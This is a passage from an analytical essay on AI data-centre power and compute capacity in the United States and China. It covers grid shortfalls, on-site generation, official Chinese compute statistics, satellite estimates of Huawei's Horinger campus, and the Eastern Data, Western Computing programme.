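They find that this spare capacity is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. A negative figure means that operators have less reserve than their rules require, so they have good reason to make new customers wait. It doesn't mean blackouts, because they still have some reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new data centres from 2028.

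The supply side of the forecast looks sound, since it fits the 2025 additions, which were worth about 14 GW of firm capacity including batteries. The demand side is much less certain. If annual additions grow at a steady rate from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, they total about 236 GW. Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI suggests that all American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Data centres that are not for AI can hardly explain the whole difference. SemiAnalysis' own data, as used by CSIS in 2025, pointed to a little over 80 GW of new capacity by 2030.

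The conclusion about on-site power holds even if the demand forecast is far too high. If developers added only 42 GW of data centres in 2030, half the forecast, and those data centres got all 20 GW of that year's new firm capacity, the grid would still supply less than half of the new sites. In practice, factories, homes and electric cars would also take some of that capacity.

### Can companies pay their way around the grid?

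Ho, Edelman, You and Denain took the opposite side in a December 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, mainly because it is cheap enough compared with chips that companies can pay for expensive workarounds. Ostrovsky repeats this argument in *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's July 2026 guide to its research.

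Pandey and colleagues describe a Texas campus with 1.4 GW of IT power and 2.3 GW of gas engines. The extra capacity allows for cooling, breakdowns and maintenance. At that ratio, a site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.64 GW of generators.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Cost for a 1 GW site | Share of the $38 billion that Epoch AI assumes for the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | $2.8–3.3 billion | 7–9% |
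| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | $2.8–3.3 billion | 7–9% |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | $4.9–6.6 billion | 13–17% |

Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year. Opening six months earlier would therefore bring in $5–6 billion, more than the cost of the turbines, although fuel and other running costs would take part of it. According to Xinhua, Huang has put the loss at about $10 billion for each quarter of delay. That is roughly four times Pandey and colleagues' estimate, and Huang has a commercial interest because he sells the chips that would sit unused.

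This argument is convincing for one company but weaker for the whole country, because a higher bid can move a buyer to the front of the queue without increasing the supply of turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power equipment now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold their places, which shuts out companies with less money. For the national total to rise, manufacturers have to expand.

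In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues found most manufacturers cautious about expanding production. GE Vernova planned to reach 24 GW of gas turbines a year, which would only restore its output of 2007 to 2016, and Siemens Energy aimed for more than 30 GW by 2028–30. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to need more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029, nearly as much as the two companies plan to make for all their customers worldwide, including ordinary utilities. Smaller suppliers have helped more than many people expected, but Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, was aiming for only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. The forecast therefore looks ambitious, and if the equipment doesn't arrive, developers will build fewer data centres.

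American companies added over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, about 44 GW a year, so slow construction isn't inherent to the American system. But demand then collapsed, and GE, which had shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, spent the following years with few orders. Horton adds that the transformer maker ABB closed factories in 2005 and blamed overcapacity. A government could reduce manufacturers' fear of another collapse by guaranteeing future orders, which state direction is well suited to do.

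Waiting times for on-site generating equipment depend heavily on its type. Horton reports waits of more than five years for large gas turbines, which then take about two more years to install. Pandey and colleagues give 18 to 36 months for most turbines adapted from jet engines and 15 to 24 months for piston engines. Companies that need power sooner rent truck-mounted generators, as xAI did in Memphis, or use old aircraft engines. Xinhua cites a New York Times report that xAI has installed eight generators in Mississippi that were converted from aircraft engines.

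Air permits can take a year or more even in Texas, but companies can sometimes choose a friendlier regulator. When Tennessee did not approve xAI's plans quickly enough, the company put a large power plant across the border in Mississippi. This speed had drawbacks for neighbours. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels in parts of Memphis rose sharply after xAI installed turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls.

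Data centres could also use less grid power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. That reduction is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. During the cuts, data centres could run on batteries or move work to another region. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter, accepts that AI services might be slower on the hottest days and considers the trade-off worthwhile. The idea could help with a shortage of generating capacity but does less for a site whose local substation is too small. Ostrovsky also notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

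Goldman Sachs has been more pessimistic. Jason Tofsky, who leads its investment banking for digital infrastructure, said "Power is probably the forever bottleneck" in a report that Mills described in October 2026. The bank still expects $7.6 trillion of capital spending on computing, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031. It seems to think expansion will be slower and less predictable, which is compatible with Epoch AI's view that companies will pay for power.

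Horton's warning, published the same month in the AI newsletter Transformer, is harder to reconcile with that view because it is about the 2030s. If American AI data centres kept growing at the rate projected for 2025 to 2030, they would need 500 GW by 2035 and use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government for eight years, argues that solar panels and batteries could supply a 100 MW site but not a gigawatt one, because any large network needs made-to-order transformers. Investment can add new transformer factories within a few years, so the argument is strongest if that investment starts late.

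Some American companies get around the shortage by buying from China. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan, and say other companies quietly buy Chinese equipment. Turbine blades also need yttrium, and the Chinese government controls exports of that metal. American companies can therefore reduce China's advantage in electrical equipment partly by importing that equipment, but only while both governments allow the trade.

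### Local opposition and the dispute over delayed projects

People living near data centres often worry about bills, noise and pollution. At Belden Brick, an Ohio manufacturer, monthly charges for reserving generating capacity rose from about $1,600 to $12,000, according to TrendForce. Data centres are only one cause of such increases. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres accounted for up to a quarter of the 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. But between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average.

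Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 directly to local opposition. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how large the projects were or how far they had got. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents often stop proposals that exist only on paper but rarely stop a well-financed project already under way. Large developers also hold land in several places and may withdraw a plan before a public vote and submit it somewhere with less opposition, so a cancelled site doesn't always mean lost capacity.

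Moratoria, which temporarily freeze new permits, have mostly affected places with few data centres. Legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratorium bills by April 2026, and four Indiana counties with no data centres had adopted their own. In Maine, where less than 5 MW was planned, the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. New York State has since imposed a moratorium, Horton reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal one for sites above 20 MW. New York's moratorium probably has little effect on AI companies, because few data centres were going to the Northeast anyway, according to CSIS. A federal moratorium would be far more serious, since developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

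In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel up to half of the American data centres due that year. The claim came from the research firm Sightline Climate, but other forecasters who use satellite images reached very different conclusions.

| Forecaster | Capacity for 2026 | Evidence on delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate, as reported by TechSpot | At least 16 GW planned | 30–50% of projects delayed or cancelled; about 5 GW under construction |
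| SynMax | 14–16 GW expected | About 2 GW had not yet cleared land |
| SemiAnalysis | 21 GW expected | Forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by less than 5% in six months |

Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They think Sightline mainly tracked large public announcements, including some from newcomers with no customers or equipment. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. That date was never realistic, so missing it is little evidence of a failing grid.

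The claim that half of American capacity is late is therefore probably wrong, but SemiAnalysis may be too optimistic. SynMax's forecast is a quarter to a third lower than SemiAnalysis's, which is a large gap for a year already in progress. Both companies sell data-centre tracking, so each has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' estimates.

### Federal and state attempts to speed things up

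The US federal government can do less about this than China's central government could, because federal law leaves retail electricity prices and most decisions about utilities' power plants to the states. President Trump declared an energy emergency in early 2025 and created a National Energy Dominance Council. CSIS urged the administration to use its emergency powers to approve power plants and transmission lines for Northern Virginia. FERC has pushed grid operators to study applications in groups instead of one at a time, which should help when dozens of projects affect the same lines. That reform took full shape only in 2025.

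In April 2026 ITIF went further, proposing that FERC let grid operators recover their costs only if they shortened their studies, and that Congress subsidise automated applications. Those changes would speed up paperwork but would not increase the supply of transformers. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, from March 2026, encourages technology companies to pay for new power infrastructure. It does not address permits, but could speed up approvals indirectly if residents stop fearing that a nearby data centre will raise their bills.

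Texas has made one of the most useful changes. Its Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their supply in some circumstances. Speculative applications slowed after it took effect. The fee is trivial for a company building a billion-dollar data centre but adds up for one filing dozens of speculative requests. Other states could copy the law within a year or two, so speculative applications aren't a structural problem for the United States.

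Transmission lines and pipelines are a harder problem because they cross many properties and sometimes several states, and each owner or agency can cause delay. A faster federal procedure existed for the New Mexico pipeline, but one missing signature disqualified the project. Congress could limit such objections, but this would weaken protections that landowners and conservation groups value.

### Is power the binding constraint now?

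Many of those warning about a power gap would gain from the remedies. OpenAI funded the CSIS report, which called electricity the binding constraint and recommended faster permits and federal support, much as Lehane did for OpenAI. Goldman Sachs advises on and finances infrastructure. SemiAnalysis sells its energy forecasts to equipment makers and investors. Xinhua, which wrote in November 2026 that power had replaced chips as the American bottleneck, is a Chinese state news agency. These interests don't make the warnings false, but evidence from construction sites and chip orders deserves more weight than forecasts of a gap.

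In 2025 CSIS stated that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had, which would make power their binding constraint. SemiAnalysis later found in its analysis of 2026 spending that the same companies would have spent even more if chip factories had been able to make enough advanced processors and memory. It described power as one of the earlier constraints. Both accounts could be right, since a company can lack power for its chips at one site while lacking chips for a data centre at another.

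Power may become the tighter limit again once spare grid capacity runs out. According to Xinhua, Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and the grid to fall 70 GW short of that. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW. Data centres can't run without power, so developers would have to eliminate the rest by postponing projects, moving them abroad or paying for more generators. The forecast doesn't show how much of each would happen.

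Power limits have not so far stopped the United States from building faster than China. Even SynMax's low figure of 14 GW for the United States in 2026 is more than half of the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues estimate for all Chinese data centres. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state", but puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's in November 2026.

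## Counting data centres: building surveys, satellite images and spending

Wang's ratio is seven to one, while others are close to two to one, mostly because they measure something different. Even for China alone, Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Racks, gigawatts and AI chips

Chinese officials measure data centre capacity in "standard racks", an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so a single cabinet of current Nvidia chips counts as 40 or more. The National Data Administration put the number in use at 13.73 million at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The total comes to about 34 GW and covers every kind of computing, from bank records to video streaming.

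Everlyn and colleagues' figure of 24 GW comes from a building-by-building survey, which probably leaves out many small server rooms that officials include.

Electricity use suggests a lower figure. Internet data services consumed 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 11 GW. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, and this official category probably misses some of them.

AI chips account for only part of that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip count in a newsletter about Chinese technology, implies that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, those chips would need a little under 4 GW.

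| Measure of Chinese data centres | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Existing, scheduled and announced sites | 74 GW |
| Official standard racks, end of 2025 | 34 GW |
| Buildings in the SemiAnalysis survey, end of 2026 | 24 GW |
| Average power use of internet data services, first half of 2026 | 11 GW |
| AI chips inside China | 4 GW |

The largest of these figures is nearly 20 times the smallest, and none of them has to be wrong.

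### Why the official exaflop totals mislead

Officials also publish the combined speed of China's computers in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. A chip's speed depends on the precision of its calculations, which is the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. An H100 can do about 67 trillion calculations a second at 32 bits, 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its reported speed can differ almost 30-fold depending on the precision used.

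Chinese statistics seem to have changed precision in this way. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported 246 EFLOPS for all Chinese computing in June 2024. A year later a vice-minister of industry gave 788 EFLOPS for AI computing alone, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会：截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). AI computing alone is very unlikely to have grown to three times the previous year's total for all computing. The older totals were probably measured at 32-bit precision and the newer ones are measured at 16-bit, which multiplies an H100's rating by about 15. In a 2023 plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government aimed for just 300 EFLOPS in 2025, 35% of it for AI.

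Comparisons with American sites can go wrong for the same reason. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI computing, at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts a single data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 2,200 EFLOPS. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI measures speed at 8 bits and the official total is at 16, according to a Chinese-language report from Xinhua. At equal precision, China has about twice as much computing capacity as the Memphis site.

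The official total converts to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, but it is not very reliable. For the same date, Internet Info Agency (2026) reports a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS from Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, so the figures from two official bodies differ by a tenth.

The growth rate is harder to explain. The ministry's total rose by 177% in a year, which would mean adding about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, had sold fewer than 0.9 million H100-equivalents in its entire history by March 2026. Imports and other Chinese chips can account for some of the difference. Part of the growth may also be older machines that the ministry had not counted before, since it announced in September that it now monitors computing power across the whole country (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing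 scale surges*, 2026).

ChinaTalk's estimate is a useful check on the official totals because it starts from chip sales, smuggling and rentals instead of official reports. It comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of those are abroad, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. The remaining 1.8 million are close to the official figure for the end of 2025, which converts to 1.6 million. The official totals therefore look roughly believable, though they presumably leave out the chips abroad.

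A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also reached 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's result depends on an assumed utilisation rate. Corvino calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed, based partly on conversations, that the whole fleet is only 20% utilised. Assuming 40% would have halved the result to 1.4 million.

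The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That requires growth of about 40% a year, far slower than the past year's. If the target is also measured at 16-bit precision, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

### Who owns the buildings and who fills them

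Everlyn and colleagues put the United States at 56 GW, more than twice their figure for China. They put the rest of Asia-Pacific at about 15 GW, Latin America at 2 GW, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at 14 GW. China therefore has about 22% of the total and the United States about half.

If Chinese developers built every project they have scheduled or announced, China would have 74 GW of data centre capacity. That would still be well below the 118 GW that DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race* (2026) forecasts for the United States in 2030.

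The ownership figures fit poorly with the idea that the state drives the buildout. State telecom carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and now own a third of it. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of Chinese capacity, or nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. GDS and VNET signed orders for 1.3 GW in the first half of 2026, but since 2024 they have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba. These tenants have good commercial reasons to want the space. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users and would need a lot of computing power with or without state direction.

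But ownership is an imperfect measure of who makes the decisions. A state carrier may build a data hall at ByteDance's request, and a private landlord may build one because a mayor asked for it. China Mobile, a state carrier, is also building its own gigawatt-scale AI parks. Private landlords depend on the power grid, in which state-owned grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan (about $746 billion) between 2026 and 2030.

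The survey is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim, in which Beijing orders the data centres and state companies build them. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which private companies decide how much computing they want and the state makes it easier to house. State direction might then explain why a ByteDance data hall opens quickly, but not the company's demand for computing.

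The private market has also produced some of the waste that people blame on planners. Everlyn and colleagues describe the Chinese industry as "retail-first", because landlords built for many small customers. AI companies later wanted large blocks of high-powered space. This mismatch helps explain how China can have both many vacant racks and a shortage of AI capacity.

Chinese technology companies are also expanding abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect their overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW, not counting hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. Some of this capacity serves foreign users. But China has plenty of power and buildings, so the likely attraction is access to Nvidia's chips, which Chinese planners can't supply.

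### Huawei's Horinger campus from above

Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger almost entirely from the outside. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI's cooling model starts with the type of each unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans:

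IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed almost exactly the same capacity.

The method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got a power estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

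Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. Two buildings in the south zone and two in the west have many more towers, enough to cool 286 MW of computers.

A finished building can still be empty, so Cottier and Bye next looked for signs of activity. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the moments a satellite records different colours. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

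This is partly why Epoch AI lists the site at 170 MW instead of 286 MW. Epoch AI first assumes that servers fill only about 76% of the racks, which lowers the total to 216 MW. It then subtracts 46 MW for the building that was not yet running. The 76% is the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's own halls could be fuller. If they were full, the site would have about a third more computing power than Epoch AI estimates.

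Cottier and Bye inferred which chips Huawei uses at Horinger from estimates of its sales over time, assuming a four-month gap between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 14 times that total and eight times the top of the range.

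Horinger is nevertheless one of the largest AI sites in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's campus at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. They may have missed some, since Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power and public permits make American sites easier to study. But a Chinese rival to Colossus 2 would be hard to overlook because, with chips like Horinger's, it would need cooling for more than 2 GW of computers.

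Official figures also suggest that China's AI chips are spread thinly. Global Times reports that the country had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025. The official minimum for a large cluster is 10,000 chips. If all 42 were that size, together they would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2.

The construction dates at Horinger do not fit China's reputation for speed. Workers began clearing the site in October 2023, and the first AI building was running in June 2025. Another was almost structurally complete by February 2025 but did not start running until about May 2026. In Memphis, clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, next to an existing building, and the site had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents by June 2026. A chip shortage could explain the delay to the second Horinger building, but some cooling towers were also missing for part of that time.

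Epoch AI expects the fourth building to raise Horinger's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. A fifth should bring it to 141,000, using 351 MW of power, in early 2028. By then the largest American site is likely to be Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI projects will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, 26 times as many as Horinger.

The projection for Horinger could be too low if Huawei soon starts more buildings there. Ulanqab is growing faster, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. That would be about a fifth of what Colossus 2 should have by the start of that year.

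### What electricity costs per unit of computing

These estimates can be used to test how much cheap Chinese electricity is worth. Dividing Horinger's 170 MW and $6.4 billion by its 81,000 H100-equivalents gives 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At full power for a year (8,760 hours), each uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours.

Subsidised data centres in China's computing hubs pay roughly 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and the American industrial average is about 9.1 cents. The table shows the yearly electricity bill at both prices for Horinger and for Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips. The bills exclude cooling, which would typically add a fifth or more to each.

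| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Yearly electricity at 5.6 cents | $1,030 | $420 |
| Yearly electricity at 9.1 cents | $1,670 | $680 |

At Horinger, the lower price saves about $640 a year per H100-equivalent, less than 1% of the capital cost. The whole site saves about $52 million a year, against an investment of $6.4 billion.

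Electricity for Colossus 2 would cost $680 a year per H100-equivalent, about a third less than for Horinger, even though its price per kilowatt-hour is higher (9.1 cents, compared with 5.6 cents). Horinger's price would have to be 3.7 cents to match that cost. The real price in Memphis may differ from 9.1 cents, because Colossus 2 gets much of its power from its own gas turbines.

Other comparisons of Chinese and American hardware give similar results. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, a post by the blogger ruima, translates a November 2025 analysis by Weijin Research that compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The Huawei system used 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation, so at the same two prices its electricity cost about 1.4 times as much. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei used 2.5 times as much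 power per calculation, the same ratio as between Horinger and Colossus 2.

That gap is equivalent to about three years of progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of Epoch AI's data on large AI systems, found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Huawei can close the gap only if its chips improve faster than Nvidia's.

The capital costs in the table are much less certain than the power figures. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt regardless of the chips, so the $79,000 is 2.1 kilowatts multiplied by $38,000 per kilowatt, not evidence of what Huawei spent. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies pay about 60% more than American ones for the same computing power, which would make the figure closer to $52,000.

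The American figure may be too high as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of a GB200 NVL72 at about $2.6 million, or roughly $14,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's model assumes $22,000 per H100-equivalent for servers and networking at Colossus 2. Some of the difference is the cost of connecting the racks.

None of this changes the conclusion about electricity. Even if Horinger had cost as little per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, cheaper electricity would save only 2% of its capital cost a year. Cheap power would become a small advantage if Chinese chips caught up in efficiency.

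### National shares and spending

Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports the speech and takes its title from Wu's forecast. Wu's figures cover all computing and are close to each country's share of data-centre power in the SemiAnalysis survey. Che put China's share at 26% in June 2024. If Che's and Wu's figures are comparable, China's share fell during its own building boom because other countries added computing even faster.

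The United States has much more AI computing than China. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, American systems had about 75% of the total performance and Chinese systems 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the true shares could be quite different. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be about 14% of the world total it uses, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chips inside China make up 9%.

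| Measure | China | United States | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computing, 2026 (Wu) | 21% of world | 46% of world | 2.2 to 1 |
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 24 GW | 56 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| AI supercomputers, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 15% of dataset | 75% of dataset | 5 to 1 |
| Largest AI site with a detailed estimate, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 123,000 H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents | 9 to 1 |

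The American lead is larger in AI chips than in data centre buildings. We would expect this if China can build and power data centres easily but struggles to get good chips for them. It could also mean that Chinese companies have less use for AI computing, or less money to spend on it.

Chinese companies certainly spend less on AI infrastructure than American ones. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms by roughly eight to one. Ma says one possible reason is that Chinese companies rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, so part of the cost appears in someone else's accounts.

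That explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. A company that rents its building but buys its own servers still pays about $26 billion of the $38 billion that Epoch AI assumes for each gigawatt. If all the Chinese firms did this and the American firms owned everything, the true ratio would be about 5.5 to 1. It would be lower still if the Chinese firms also rented many of their chips from state-backed operators. But American companies rent buildings too, and Chinese companies get less computing for their money.

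Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's figure of $670 billion for the largest American companies in 2026 averages about $168 billion a quarter, over eight times as much. The Chinese total leaves out ByteDance, which is private and spends more than any of the three. If ByteDance spent $10 billion a quarter, the ratio would fall to between five and six to one.

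Companies in both countries are running short of cash to pay for this. In the second quarter, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow for the first time on record, meaning that they invested more cash than their businesses generated. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Chinese state banks could lend more to keep the boom going, which would be a real advantage if Chinese companies mainly lacked money. But while export controls keep good chips scarce, some of the extra lending would probably just raise chip prices.

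## The Eastern Data, Western Computing programme as a test case

Private companies seem to decide how much computing China builds, but the government has tried to decide where it goes. In February 2022 it launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to inland regions with spare land and renewable power. The programme is the closest thing to a test of state direction in AI infrastructure, though an imperfect one, because planners designed it before the chatbot boom.

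### Aims, hubs and targets

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the programme as one of a series of national transfer projects that began with water, electricity and gas. In 2022, the east had 80% of China's computing and the west had 70% of the country's renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (Irene and Nick, 2026). The NDRC, the central planning ministry, justified moving computing west by arguing that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude chips and construction, which cost far more. The better reasons for the move were to relieve eastern grids and to use surplus wind and solar power.

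The NDRC named four inland hubs in December 2021 and added four more two months later, as Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters* describes. Three of the later four surround the biggest eastern cities, so the programme was not purely western. Hanso compiled each hub's targets and what it had reported by 2024.

| Hub | Clusters | Reported by 2024 (EFLOPS) | Goal (EFLOPS) |
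| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 | 50 by 2025 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | No total | Wuhu: over 45 by 2027 |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 | No goal for Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 | Sichuan: 40 by 2027; Chongqing: 35 by 2026 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 | 150 by 2025 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 | 100 by 2025 |
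| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 | 800 by 2027 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 | 79 by 2025 |

Even without the Yangtze hub, these numbers add up to 278 EFLOPS, more than the 268 that the central government reported for all of China in September 2024. Ningxia's figures are at 16-bit precision, which gives higher numbers than the 32-bit precision used for the national total, and some other local governments probably also chose 16-bit.

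Officials also set targets for utilisation. A July 2021 plan from the industry ministry (MIIT) called for a national average of 55% by the end of that year and more than 60% by the end of 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese government calls for 200 exaflops of data center compute by 2023*. Western sites had a lower target, though critics often hold them to the 60% figure. A December 2021 government plan aimed to raise western utilisation from 30% to more than 50%, according to China Services Info's *Green data centers in focus*.

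Hub status brought investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, and central funds and very long-term treasury bonds helped to pay for it. Beijing foresaw the risk of overbuilding. In the December 2021 plan that set the western target, it also directed new large data centres to the designated clusters and instructed local governments not to offer preferential policies, at least "in principle", as Global Times reported, but many offered them anyway.

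### What the programme built

By June 2024 the eight hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) of direct investment, and more than 200 billion yuan including related spending, according to the head of the National Data Administration, cited by Hanso. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, even the larger sum would equip less than 1 GW of AI data centres. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, reports that state investment in data-centre projects was 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023.

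Some accounts credit the programme with too much. The Strategist attributes 633 large data centres to it, but Hanso gives the same number as the national total for 2023, a year after the launch. Guizhou's data-centre industry began in 2013, before the programme began, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

It is also unclear how far computing has moved west. Irene and Nick list the ten provinces and cities with the most data-centre chips in 2025, using figures from a research institute under MIIT. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, and only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are western. They conclude that most new sites are in the cheap outskirts of rich eastern cities. 钛媒体's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原*, which the outlet labels as AI-generated, cites the same institute for the claim that the eight hubs hold 87.3% of China's AI computing. That could be true without any move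 west, because the hubs include the land around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

### How empty were the western sites?

The most quoted figure, that western data centres run at 20 to 30% of capacity, comes from a Reuters report of July 2025. Developing Telecoms' summary of the report puts utilisation at "as low as" 20 to 30%, which makes the figure the bottom of the range, although many later articles treat it as typical. Hanso cites a Beijing telecommunications association's finding that only 34 to 41% of racks were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters.

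The official utilisation rate was already 30% at the start, so low utilisation predates the programme, which then failed to fix it. But use can grow a lot while the rate barely changes. Suppose a cluster grows from 100,000 racks at 30% utilisation to 300,000 at 35%. Defenders of the programme could accurately say that busy racks rose from 30,000 to 105,000, and critics that empty racks rose from 70,000 to 195,000.

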